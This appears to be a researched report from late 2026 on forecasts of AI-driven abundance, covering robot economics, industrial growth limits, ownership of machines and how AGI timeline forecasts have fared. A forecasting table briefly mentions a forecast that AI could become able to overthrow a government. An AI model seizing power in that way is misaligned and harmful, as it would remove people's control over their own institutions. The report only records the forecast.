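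The leading candidates are ageing clocks, formulas that estimate a person's "biological age", usually from chemical marks on the DNA in a blood sample. *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* notes that "biological age" has no generally accepted definition. The best-known early clock, published by Steve Horvath in 2013, estimates calendar age to within about four years. That is impressive but of limited use, since people's calendar age is usually already known. Newer clocks are trained on records of who died and when, and in large groups they predict deaths better than calendar age alone.

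The clocks are much less dependable for individuals and trials. In 2022 researchers found that several popular clocks could give results up to nine years apart when a laboratory measured the same sample twice, although better statistics removed most of this error. A deeper problem is that different clocks can give different results. In the CALERIE trial, healthy adults tried to eat a quarter less for two years and managed about half of that reduction. One clock indicated that their ageing had slowed by 2 to 3 per cent, while two others showed no significant change. Nobody can tell which clock was right without knowing how long the participants will live.

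Researchers could test the clocks faster by using stored blood samples from finished trials of treatments that saved lives, such as blood-pressure drugs. If the change in a clock during the first year predicted how many deaths a treatment prevented over the next ten, regulators would have some reason to trust it. AI could search for better clocks in the same samples. But those treatments added a few years of life at most, and a clock that predicted their effects correctly could still be wrong about a drug meant to add seventy.

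## Ending scarcity

An end to scarcity would be much easier to verify than an end to ageing, because statistics show changes in hunger and prices within a year or two. But people use "scarcity" for at least three problems. Hundreds of millions of people can't get enough food or a decent home. Most goods cost money, because making them takes labour, machines and materials. And economists call anything scarce, even a billionaire's free time, if having more of it means giving up something else.

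Forecasters mostly describe a world in which everyone's basic needs are met and goods are very cheap. None of the outcomes they foresee would end scarcity in the economist's sense. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks that within a decade or so of full automation, the world could give every human the living standard of a wealthy American. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and foresee billionaire lifestyles for everyone, as does Muehlhauser, who foresees food and housing as abundant as air. Amodei was more cautious about poverty than about disease. In 2024 he called 20 per cent annual growth in developing countries a dream scenario, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to about China's level of income in 5 to 10 years.

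### Factories that build factories

All of them except Amodei's rely on some version of an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast because robots and factories can build more of themselves. Today the supply of workers limits production, since extra machines are little use without people to run them. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, AI first designs robots and directs the people who build them. The robots then take over manual work, eventually extracting the ore, making the parts, assembling more robots and building the power stations. Once a shortage of workers no longer limits production, growth depends on how long things take to build and on the supply of materials and energy.

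Suppose that an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years. Three-quarters of the factories do this, while the rest make goods for people. Every two years, 100 factories become 175, so the doubling time is

2 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.75 ≈ 2.5 years.

That is growth of 32 per cent a year, which would increase the supply of goods for people 16-fold in ten years. The example leaves out wear and tear. If a tenth of the factories wore out every two years, 100 factories would become 165 in that time, and their number would double in 2.8 years.

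If automated factories began with 1 per cent of today's industrial output, they would need more than 16 years at this rate to match existing industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect outside investors to speed up the early stages.

Binder replaced the invented figure of two years with one calculated from data. The American government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and separate tables of the equipment each one owns. From these he calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything. In a simplified version, $100 of machinery produces $90 of new machinery a year while $10 of the old wears out, so the stock grows at a rate of 80 per cent a year. Binder's more technical *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives almost the same rate, 79 per cent, for factories running as hard as they would in an emergency.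 At that rate, output doubles in less than eleven months.

Construction delays and consumption slow this growth. At this rate, the economy would more than double while materials were tied up in a two-year building project. But the average delay is only about half the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually. With construction delays included, Binder still gets a doubling time of well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

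This calculation assumes no new science, so it doesn't depend on whether AI speeds up research. It does assume that AI can do every job at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. Today's economy also makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for the transition, and electricity generation would take about four years to double. Investors would outbid households for materials and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive.

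Giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubles every 20 months, a tenfold rise takes five and a half years, and the transition adds several more. Binder's estimate of a "decade or so" therefore follows from his assumptions.

One commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* doubts that producers of cutting-edge chips could double their output every year. Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. But production of something that makes up a small share of the cost can still be hard to expand, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Binder concedes that his tables could hide a bottleneck like this inside a larger industry.

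*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still advised against high confidence, partly because nobody knew how much regulation and physical bottlenecks would matter. Binder's work makes it less likely that physical bottlenecks would prevent fast growth, if the robots work.

### What a robot earns

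MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. It costs $100,000 and does a job that pays $50,000 a year. Because it works almost around the clock and takes no holidays, it does the work of five people, worth $250,000. Electricity, computing, maintenance and depreciation cost $25,000, so the robot repays its price in

100,000 ÷ (250,000 − 25,000) ≈ 0.44 years,

or just over five months. If its owners spent all the earnings on more robots, their stock would double about that often. Binder is more optimistic still. His $30,000 robot replaces labour costing $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks.

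The $100,000 price is realistic. UBTECH, a Chinese manufacturer, sold 1,079 full-size humanoid robots in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). That is about 760,000 yuan ($114,000) each, although the total includes some services. Binder points to a much cheaper robot, the Unitree G1, which starts at around $13,500. But the G1 is 127 cm tall and its battery lasts about two hours, according to *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире* (iXBT, 2026), so it couldn't replace most factory workers.

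Working hours and speed are much further from the example. A humanoid called Figure 02 worked for 1,250 hours in 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. Its only task was loading metal parts, and it loaded 90,000. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that humanoids at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The table combines the hours at BMW with the speed at ZhaoFeng.

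| | MacAskill and Moorhouse's robot | A 2026 robot, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $114,000 |
| Hours worked per year | 8,760 | 1,360 |
| Speed compared with a person | 100% | 40% |
| Value of a year's work | $250,000 | $15,500 |
| Time to repay its price | 5 months | never, if it costs $25,000 a year to run |

No single robot has exactly these figures, and one that sits idle most of the time would cost less to run. But the result fits the lack of evidence that humanoids pay for themselves. Centrum.cz reports that nobody has publicly documented a payback on a factory line, and PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* reports that the industry counts machines shipped and hours logged. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, has proposed a better measure, which multiplies the number of robots by their working hours and efficiency. By that measure, the 2026 robot in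 the table does less than a third of one person's job.

Durability is another problem. In October 2026 Elon Musk said Tesla would deliver its Optimus robot to outside customers around the end of 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla first has to improve the AI and the hands and make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse's ideal robot would earn less than $19,000 a month, so it would have to last more than five months to repay its price.

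None of these problems looks permanent. A BMW manager quoted in Clubic's *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles* said the robots were still slower than people but improving quickly. Training data may be the hardest shortage to fix. City News Service estimates that a general-purpose robot model needs tens of millions of hours of real experience, while only about 500,000 hours are available worldwide. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks. If 10,000 of them each practised for 2,000 hours in the first year, they would produce 20 million hours of experience.

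Robots are not yet multiplying fast enough for an industrial explosion. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of industrial robots grew 9 per cent in 2025, a rate that would double it every eight years. Most of these are specialised machines such as welding arms. Humanoid production is growing much faster, but counts differ widely. An industry body quoted by Liao says that China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, while figures from a market research firm in Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* imply only about 19,000 worldwide. Many humanoids aren't doing ordinary jobs. About 7,000 went to industrial and professional users in 2025, and DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* reports that buyers wanted many of them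 to generate training data.

Politics could also slow the spread of robots. Clubic reports that the United States banned imports of most Chinese mobile robots, including humanoids, in July 2026, and that Hyundai workers in South Korea went on strike to demand a say in how the company uses robots. Binder argues that a country that refused robots would fall far behind one that allowed them, so some country would allow them. This is a good reason to think a halt wouldn't be permanent, but bans in some countries could still delay robots by years.

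### Why the returns would fall

The $50,000 salary in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example reflects a scarcity of workers. As robots multiplied, competition among them would drive down the price of their work. Suppose investors kept buying robots until the return fell to 10 per cent a year. A $100,000 robot would then need to earn only $35,000 a year, or about $4 an hour, to cover its running costs and provide that return. It would take ten years to repay its purchase price, up from five months.

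MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the high returns would last only until the market was saturated. That could take a long time. If each robot did the work of five people, 300 million robots could do the work of 1.5 billion people, about two-fifths of the world's workforce. Tesla's planned factory, at its full rate of a million robots a year, would take 300 years to build that many.

Falling prices for robot labour also wouldn't stop production from growing, because robots would make new robots cheaper to build. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time cumulative production has doubled. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot by 97.5 per cent, to about $2,500. The comparison is optimistic, though, because solar panels, unlike robots, have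 no moving parts to wear out.

### How far production could grow

Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth about 10,000 times as fast as people use it, so production has room to grow enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the sunlight falling on less than 2 per cent of the oceans could supply 100 times as much energy as people now use. But they assume strong sunlight day and night and panels that waste none of it. With average sunlight and panels that convert 22 per cent of it, the panels would have to cover about an eighth of the oceans, an area roughly the size of Asia. A somewhat smaller area might be enough, because using electricity wastes less energy than burning fuel.

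Their solar project would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the estimated total in all known and undiscovered deposits. The Earth's crust contains far more, and by their figures the project would use only about 0.015 per cent of that copper (the paper says 15 per cent, apparently by mistake). But ordinary rock is only about 0.006 per cent copper. To get the missing 13 billion tonnes from it, miners would have to process more than 200 trillion tonnes of rock, about 2,000 times all the material people now extract in a year. Engineers would almost certainly use aluminium instead wherever they could.

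Metals would hardly slow growth during the economy's first few doublings. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, which lowers the growth rate from 79 per cent to about 77. Oil is scarcer, and building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. If the economy switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

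Heat sets a stricter limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today's use adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is negligible. If energy use grew a hundredfold and the increase came from nuclear power, it would add about 4 watts per square metre. That is slightly more than the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and it would eventually warm the planet by roughly 3°C. Solar power would add less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground or sea anyway.

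The table shows how soon growth would reach these limits if energy use rose in step with output.

| Energy use compared with today | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every 2.5 years | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 8 years | roughly wealthy American living standards for all |
| 100 times | 7 years | 17 years | about 3°C of warming if the energy is nuclear |
| 10,000 times | 13 years | 33 years | all the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
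| 1 billion times | 30 years | 75 years | less than a thousandth of the Sun's output |

An industrial explosion on Earth could last a few decades at most before it needed all of the Earth's sunlight, unless output grew much faster than energy use. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the explosion's peak growth could be even faster than this implies, because fruit flies can double their total weight in less than a week. An economy that doubled weekly would reach the sunlight limit after about three months. Growth of 2 per cent a year would take more than 450 years to reach it.

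People might also stop wanting more. Another commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* asks who would buy a car every other day. Others answer that governments could enter arms races, or that whoever controls the machines could spend the output on some grand project. Neither would do much for ordinary people's living standards. A tenfold increase, which is well within the physical limits, would matter far more to them.

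### What machines cannot multiply

Robots could build a million more flats, but they couldn't put them all beside the same park. They could build taller towers and faster trains, which would bring more homes within reach of a city centre, but some locations would still be better than others. Status can't grow for everyone either, because only a tenth of a country's people can be in its richest tenth, however rich the country becomes. The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how they compare with what other people have.

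Human attention is limited too. An AI could teach every child in the world at once, but a parent who wants a human teacher must compete with other parents for that teacher's time.

As manufactured goods get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on whatever stays scarce. Suppose a household spends $80 of every $100 on goods that machines can make and $20 on good locations, status and other people's time. If the machine-made goods become 100 times cheaper and the household buys ten times as many, it spends $8 on them and has $92 left for everything else. If every household did the same and the supply of scarce things stayed fixed, the prices of those things would rise 4.6-fold.

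In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described a related effect in the performing arts. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has risen because they could earn more in other jobs. Concerts have therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Farming, by contrast, has shrunk as a share of the economy because it became so productive. It employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and now produces less than 1 per cent of GDP.

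MacAskill and Moorhouse use Baumol's effect to explain why GDP could grow much more slowly than physical production. Binder agrees that human services would become expensive compared with goods, but says this wouldn't stop factories from multiplying. He is right about the factories, but human services stay expensive only if workers have other well-paid options. If robots took most of the well-paid jobs, musicians and nannies might become cheap to hire, at least for people rich enough to own robots.

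### Who owns the machines

Cheap goods help only people who have something to pay with, and most people pay with their wages. If robots did manual work for $4 an hour, a person doing the same work couldn't charge much more. That wouldn't necessarily make workers poorer, because if everything became ten times cheaper, $4 would buy what $40 buys now. But land wouldn't get that much cheaper, so a worker could own plenty of appliances and still struggle to pay the rent.

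Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when the owners of machines could pay for further automation without workers' savings. Suppose automation requires $20 of investment for every $100 of national income. If the owners receive $50 and save 30 per cent of it, they provide $15, and workers have to provide the other $5. If the owners' income rises to $70, they save $21 and can finance automation alone, which Edhan and Hellman call "breakaway". Before that point, automation can undermine itself by cutting the wages that help to pay for it. Breakaway becomes easier as income shifts towards the owners, even if total output falls slightly.

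Their model doesn't predict when this will happen, and it allows very different outcomes for workers. More artificial labour lowers workers' total income if it replaces them easily, and raises it if it mostly complements their work. Close to full automation, total wages could collapse because few jobs remain, while the people still in those jobs earn as much as before.

Edhan and Hellman also describe several related models. In one by Restrepo (2025), labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power expands, but if the economy grew 100-fold, even a 1 per cent share would equal everyone's combined income today. Lagarda and colleagues (2026) study how household income and saving depend on who owns AI. In a model by Caballero (2026), income shifts towards capital, wealth affects how much people save, and the economy can settle into a self-sustaining state with much more capital.

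Binder argues that governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live off oil revenue can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Abundance might then depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

Producing enough of a good does not by itself end scarcity, as hunger shows. The world's farms supply nearly 3,000 calories per person per day, more than people need, yet the United Nations estimated that about 673 million people went hungry in 2024. If each of them lacked 300 calories a day, less than 1 per cent of the world's food supply would fill the gap. Most hungry people are too poor to buy the food, or live where war keeps it from reaching them.

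The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that people can starve even where there is enough food if they have nothing to exchange for it. By his figures, Bengal had 13 per cent more food in 1943, when a famine killed millions of people, than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages hadn't kept up. Historians dispute the harvest figures, but Sen's general point holds. Workers replaced by robots could face the same problem in a much richer world.

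Most proposals would therefore give people an income that doesn't depend on work. In January 2026 Amodei favoured progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), argued for heavy taxes on capital, which countries would have to coordinate because capital can move abroad. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest taxing consumption as wages shrink, and taxing AI systems once they use much of what the economy produces.

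A government could also own some of the machines. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a public fund since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. If output grew tenfold and four-fifths of it went to the owners of machines, a fund that owned an eighth of the machines would receive as much as the whole economy produces today. The fund would have to reinvest part of this income to keep its share, but paying out even half would provide a very large dividend. The fund would be much cheaper to set up before the machines became valuable.

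National funds would do nothing for countries that owned few machines. Rich countries gave about 0.3 per cent of their national income as foreign aid in 2024. If their incomes grew tenfold and they gave the same share, aid would come to roughly $2 trillion a year, or about $8 a day for each person who went hungry in 2024. That would buy enough food for all of them, but it wouldn't get the food to people in war zones.

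## What forecasters expect and how such forecasts have fared

Most forecasts of abundance and of an end to disease count from the point when AI can replace human researchers. Their dates therefore depend on when that happens, how much faster technology then advances, and how long new technology takes to reach people. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another, but many forecasts combine all three into a single date.

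### When AI will match the best researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it that way. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of the adults and 91 per cent of the staff who answered expected AI to be capable of such a discovery by 2030. In a second poll in September, 44 per cent of adults expected this, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

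The adults' figure leaves out people who answered "don't know". A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), puts their share at 12 to 21 per cent, depending on the question, so only about a third of everyone asked in August expected such a discovery to be possible by 2030. Making one discovery is also easier than matching the best researchers year after year. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so some people may have thought AI was already close to making such a discovery.

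The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and other forecasters, set a much higher bar in a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on the market that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

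The institute asked how likely most of the panel was to agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, when. The median expert answered 80 per cent and 2050. Superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions, answered 80 per cent and 2047. Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. The experts' 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 rests on the same assumption, so their overall chance by that year is about 20 per cent (0.8 × 0.25). Their overall chance would pass 50 per cent only in the late 2050s.

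These dates are compatible with much earlier ones for research, because an AI could lead every science before it could outdo most lawyers and accountants at their own jobs. The panel also answered before AI's mathematical results of the autumn, and one of its shorter-term forecasts was met before the survey closed. The panel expected the best AI to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but on 8 May METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

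Prominent individuals mostly expect AI to match top researchers much sooner. In the table, Hassabis's forecast comes from The Free Press Journal, Shane Legg's from the news site Digg, and that of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano from Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The others come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) and Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo.

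| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | AI able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Eli Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | probably 2027 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | within 2 to 3 years |
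| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

The milestones differ almost as much as the dates. Legg's "minimal AGI" only has to do the mental work a typical person can do. Hassabis has proposed a far harder test, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity.

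Much of the recent change in forecasts goes back to one report. After three months inside Anthropic, METR's researchers estimated in November that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland had expected superhuman AI researchers around 2030 and now expects them in 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Lifland's forecast could easily move back, since it shifted three years in three months, mostly because of a rough estimate for a single company. Mowshowitz thinks the group is a little overconfident and puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

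Patel also cites the METR report, but the sudden success of AI in mathematics did more to change his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He concedes that AI still seems unable to ask deep new questions, but argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because an AI company only wants a method that works, whereas mathematicians want new concepts. He thinks enormous persistence in combining known ideas can produce such methods. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A friend of his at an AI company believes people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

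Erdil's main doubt is about the software loop, which would have to make AI many orders of magnitude better at using a fixed stock of chips and data before it faded. He thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of that in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the recent gains in mathematics and code are a sign of what is coming in other fields. He suspects that intelligence consists of a great many separate skills, each of which AI developers would have to work on, so being good at mathematics and code would not make an AI quick to learn everything else. He also points out that AI has done little so far to improve most other jobs.

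Nearly all of these people have something to gain from being believed. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI. Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion and pointed investors to $40 trillion a year of knowledge work in its filing, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*. Lifland and his colleagues want governments to slow AI down, which sounds more urgent if the danger is a year away. Patel makes his living from an audience that cares about AI. But people inside the companies also see models that outsiders haven't seen, and people at the same company can disagree. Erdil works at the same company as Hassabis and Legg but expects to wait more than ten years longer than they do.

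### How much faster technology would advance

Economists expect little acceleration even if AI becomes extremely capable. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected forecasts of American economic growth for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Their respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, and 38 highly accurate forecasters, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent a year, slightly above the usual official projections.

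The economists also forecast growth under a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish in months or days what used to take years. Under that scenario, they expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, far below what a century of progress in a decade would require.

The economists might have been thinking of weak links, as Jones and Tonetti do in their simulations. The survey's instructions also included a reminder that regulation or social norms could delay the use of AI. But it is hard to imagine research moving ten times faster for twenty years with so little effect, and some respondents may have kept their forecasts close to past growth rates. The survey ended before most of the mathematical results described earlier.

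In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a question that is closer to the claim about designed minds. The researchers, who had all published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, were asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then estimated how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically as a result, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20 per cent within two years of machines reaching that level and 80 per cent within thirty. The survey is ten years old, and its respondents were experts on AI rather than on growth.

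Anthropic's poll also produced growth forecasts, though participants did not have to name a growth rate. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers about AI's abilities and use into an economic model. The median American's answers implied growth of 5.4 per cent in 2030, and the median Anthropic employee's implied 17.1 per cent. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, Anthropic had earlier used the same model for three scenarios, and growth reached 15 per cent a year in the one it called "extreme". The median employee's answers therefore implied faster growth than the company's own extreme scenario.

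Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. In the Anthropic poll, the largest source of the gap in projected growth was instead how much time people expected AI to save. But Anthropic put everyone's answers through the same model, which removes most disagreement about how an economy responds to AI, so the finding by Karger and colleagues is the better guide to why experts disagree.

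A forecaster can expect full automation to come late and still think it could cause explosive growth. Erdil expects it later than most people in the table, yet he and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

### When people would benefit

Far fewer forecasters give dates for the benefits. Two exceptions are Amodei, who gives 2036 for defeating the major diseases, and Kurzweil, who gives 2032 for longevity escape velocity. No survey here asked about either. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered the closest question, rating AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity and another 35 per cent that it would matter at least as much as agriculture. These figures are hard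 to reconcile with their roughly 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, unless AI could transform society without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI.

The scale measures importance rather than benefit. When asked directly, 58 per cent of the experts and 42 per cent of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be good. Conversable Economist expects the effect on growth to stay modest for a decade or two, partly because computers have become about 100 million times more powerful since the early 1970s but their users have not become nearly that much more productive.

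### How earlier forecasts turned out

Michael Anissimov's *Top Ten Transhumanist Technologies* is a useful test because it covers both computing and medicine. The list is undated, but Anissimov wrote that the video game Crysis would come out "later this year", which suggests he wrote it in 2007, since the game came out that November. Only five of his predictions have even a rough date.

| Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
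|---|---|---|
| A cure for the nerve disease ALS, which "could only be a few years" away | early 2010s | No cure; one drug slows a rare inherited form |
| Medicine adds over a year of life per year | about 2027 | Gains of a few months at best |
| Good full-body touch suits at supermarket prices | mid-to-late 2020s | Not on sale |
| Virtual reality that starts to be indistinguishable from the real thing | 2020s | Not yet |
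| Hidden implants that improve hearing, sight or metabolism, or link brains to computers | 2020s and 2030s | A few patients have brain implants |

None of these has clearly come true, though only the ALS cure is overdue. Anissimov put AGI at the top of his list but gave no date for it, so his record doesn't show whether he was better at forecasting AI than medicine. He expected one of a handful of theorists working on it to succeed eventually, but the most capable systems have come from large companies with enormous computers. His undated remark that altering inherited human genes was "only a matter of time" came true in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies.

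Kurzweil has a longer record. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he judged 86 per cent of the 2009 predictions correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to assess them, and they judged only about half of them correct. Armstrong's volunteers also assessed about a hundred predictions for 2019, and judged more than half false and only about a quarter at least weakly true. Kurzweil had predicted a life expectancy of over 100 by then, but the American figure was just under 79. In the same book he also predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, which seemed absurd to many people at the time but no longer does.

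Sceptical forecasts have done worst in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Christiano, now one of the most aggressive forecasters, also put it at about 8 per cent that year. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Even after that, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of AI solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially, by 2040. That is about 6 per cent a year if spread evenly. AI did one or the other twice in the following year or so. *You Won't Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that the Fields medallist Terence Tao had not expected a genuine advance on the Riemann hypothesis before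 2050, even with AI's help.

In 2025 Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The forecasting site Metaculus compared the ten best AI systems with ten professionals on questions from May to August 2026, and the two groups finished in a statistical tie.

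Optimists have also been wrong about AI, and for much longer. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam found that the length of real tasks AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the best-known forecasts implied. But Lifland and colleagues think the speedup of research by AI is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the scenario some of them published in 2025. Both could be right, because Naam looked at tasks in everyday work and Lifland's group at the pace of progress.

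### Digital and physical forecasts

The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues allows a slightly fairer comparison, because the researchers it surveyed predicted both kinds of result. They expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026 and to drive lorries better than people by 2027. Essay-writing arrived about three years early, but driverless lorries still run on only a few routes. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems, including choosing what to prove, by around 2060, and it has already made most of the progress needed.

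On this evidence, forecasters since about 2015 have expected digital abilities too late, and advances in medicine and in machines that work in the physical world too early. But the evidence is only a few dozen predictions, many of them famous because they were so wrong. There are also clear exceptions. In the spring of 2020 many experts doubted that anyone could produce a COVID-19 vaccine within 18 months, and solar panel prices have repeatedly fallen faster than official forecasters expected.

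The speed of feedback may matter more than whether a technology is digital or physical. Solar panel manufacturers learn from each of the millions of panels they make, while a researcher testing a treatment for ageing may wait decades for a result. If so, forecasts could prove too cautious for batteries or materials and too hopeful for longevity.

Predictions recorded before the outcome is known make a better test, because nobody can choose them after seeing which ones failed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the conversation with Patel, Erdil predicted that by then AI would be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
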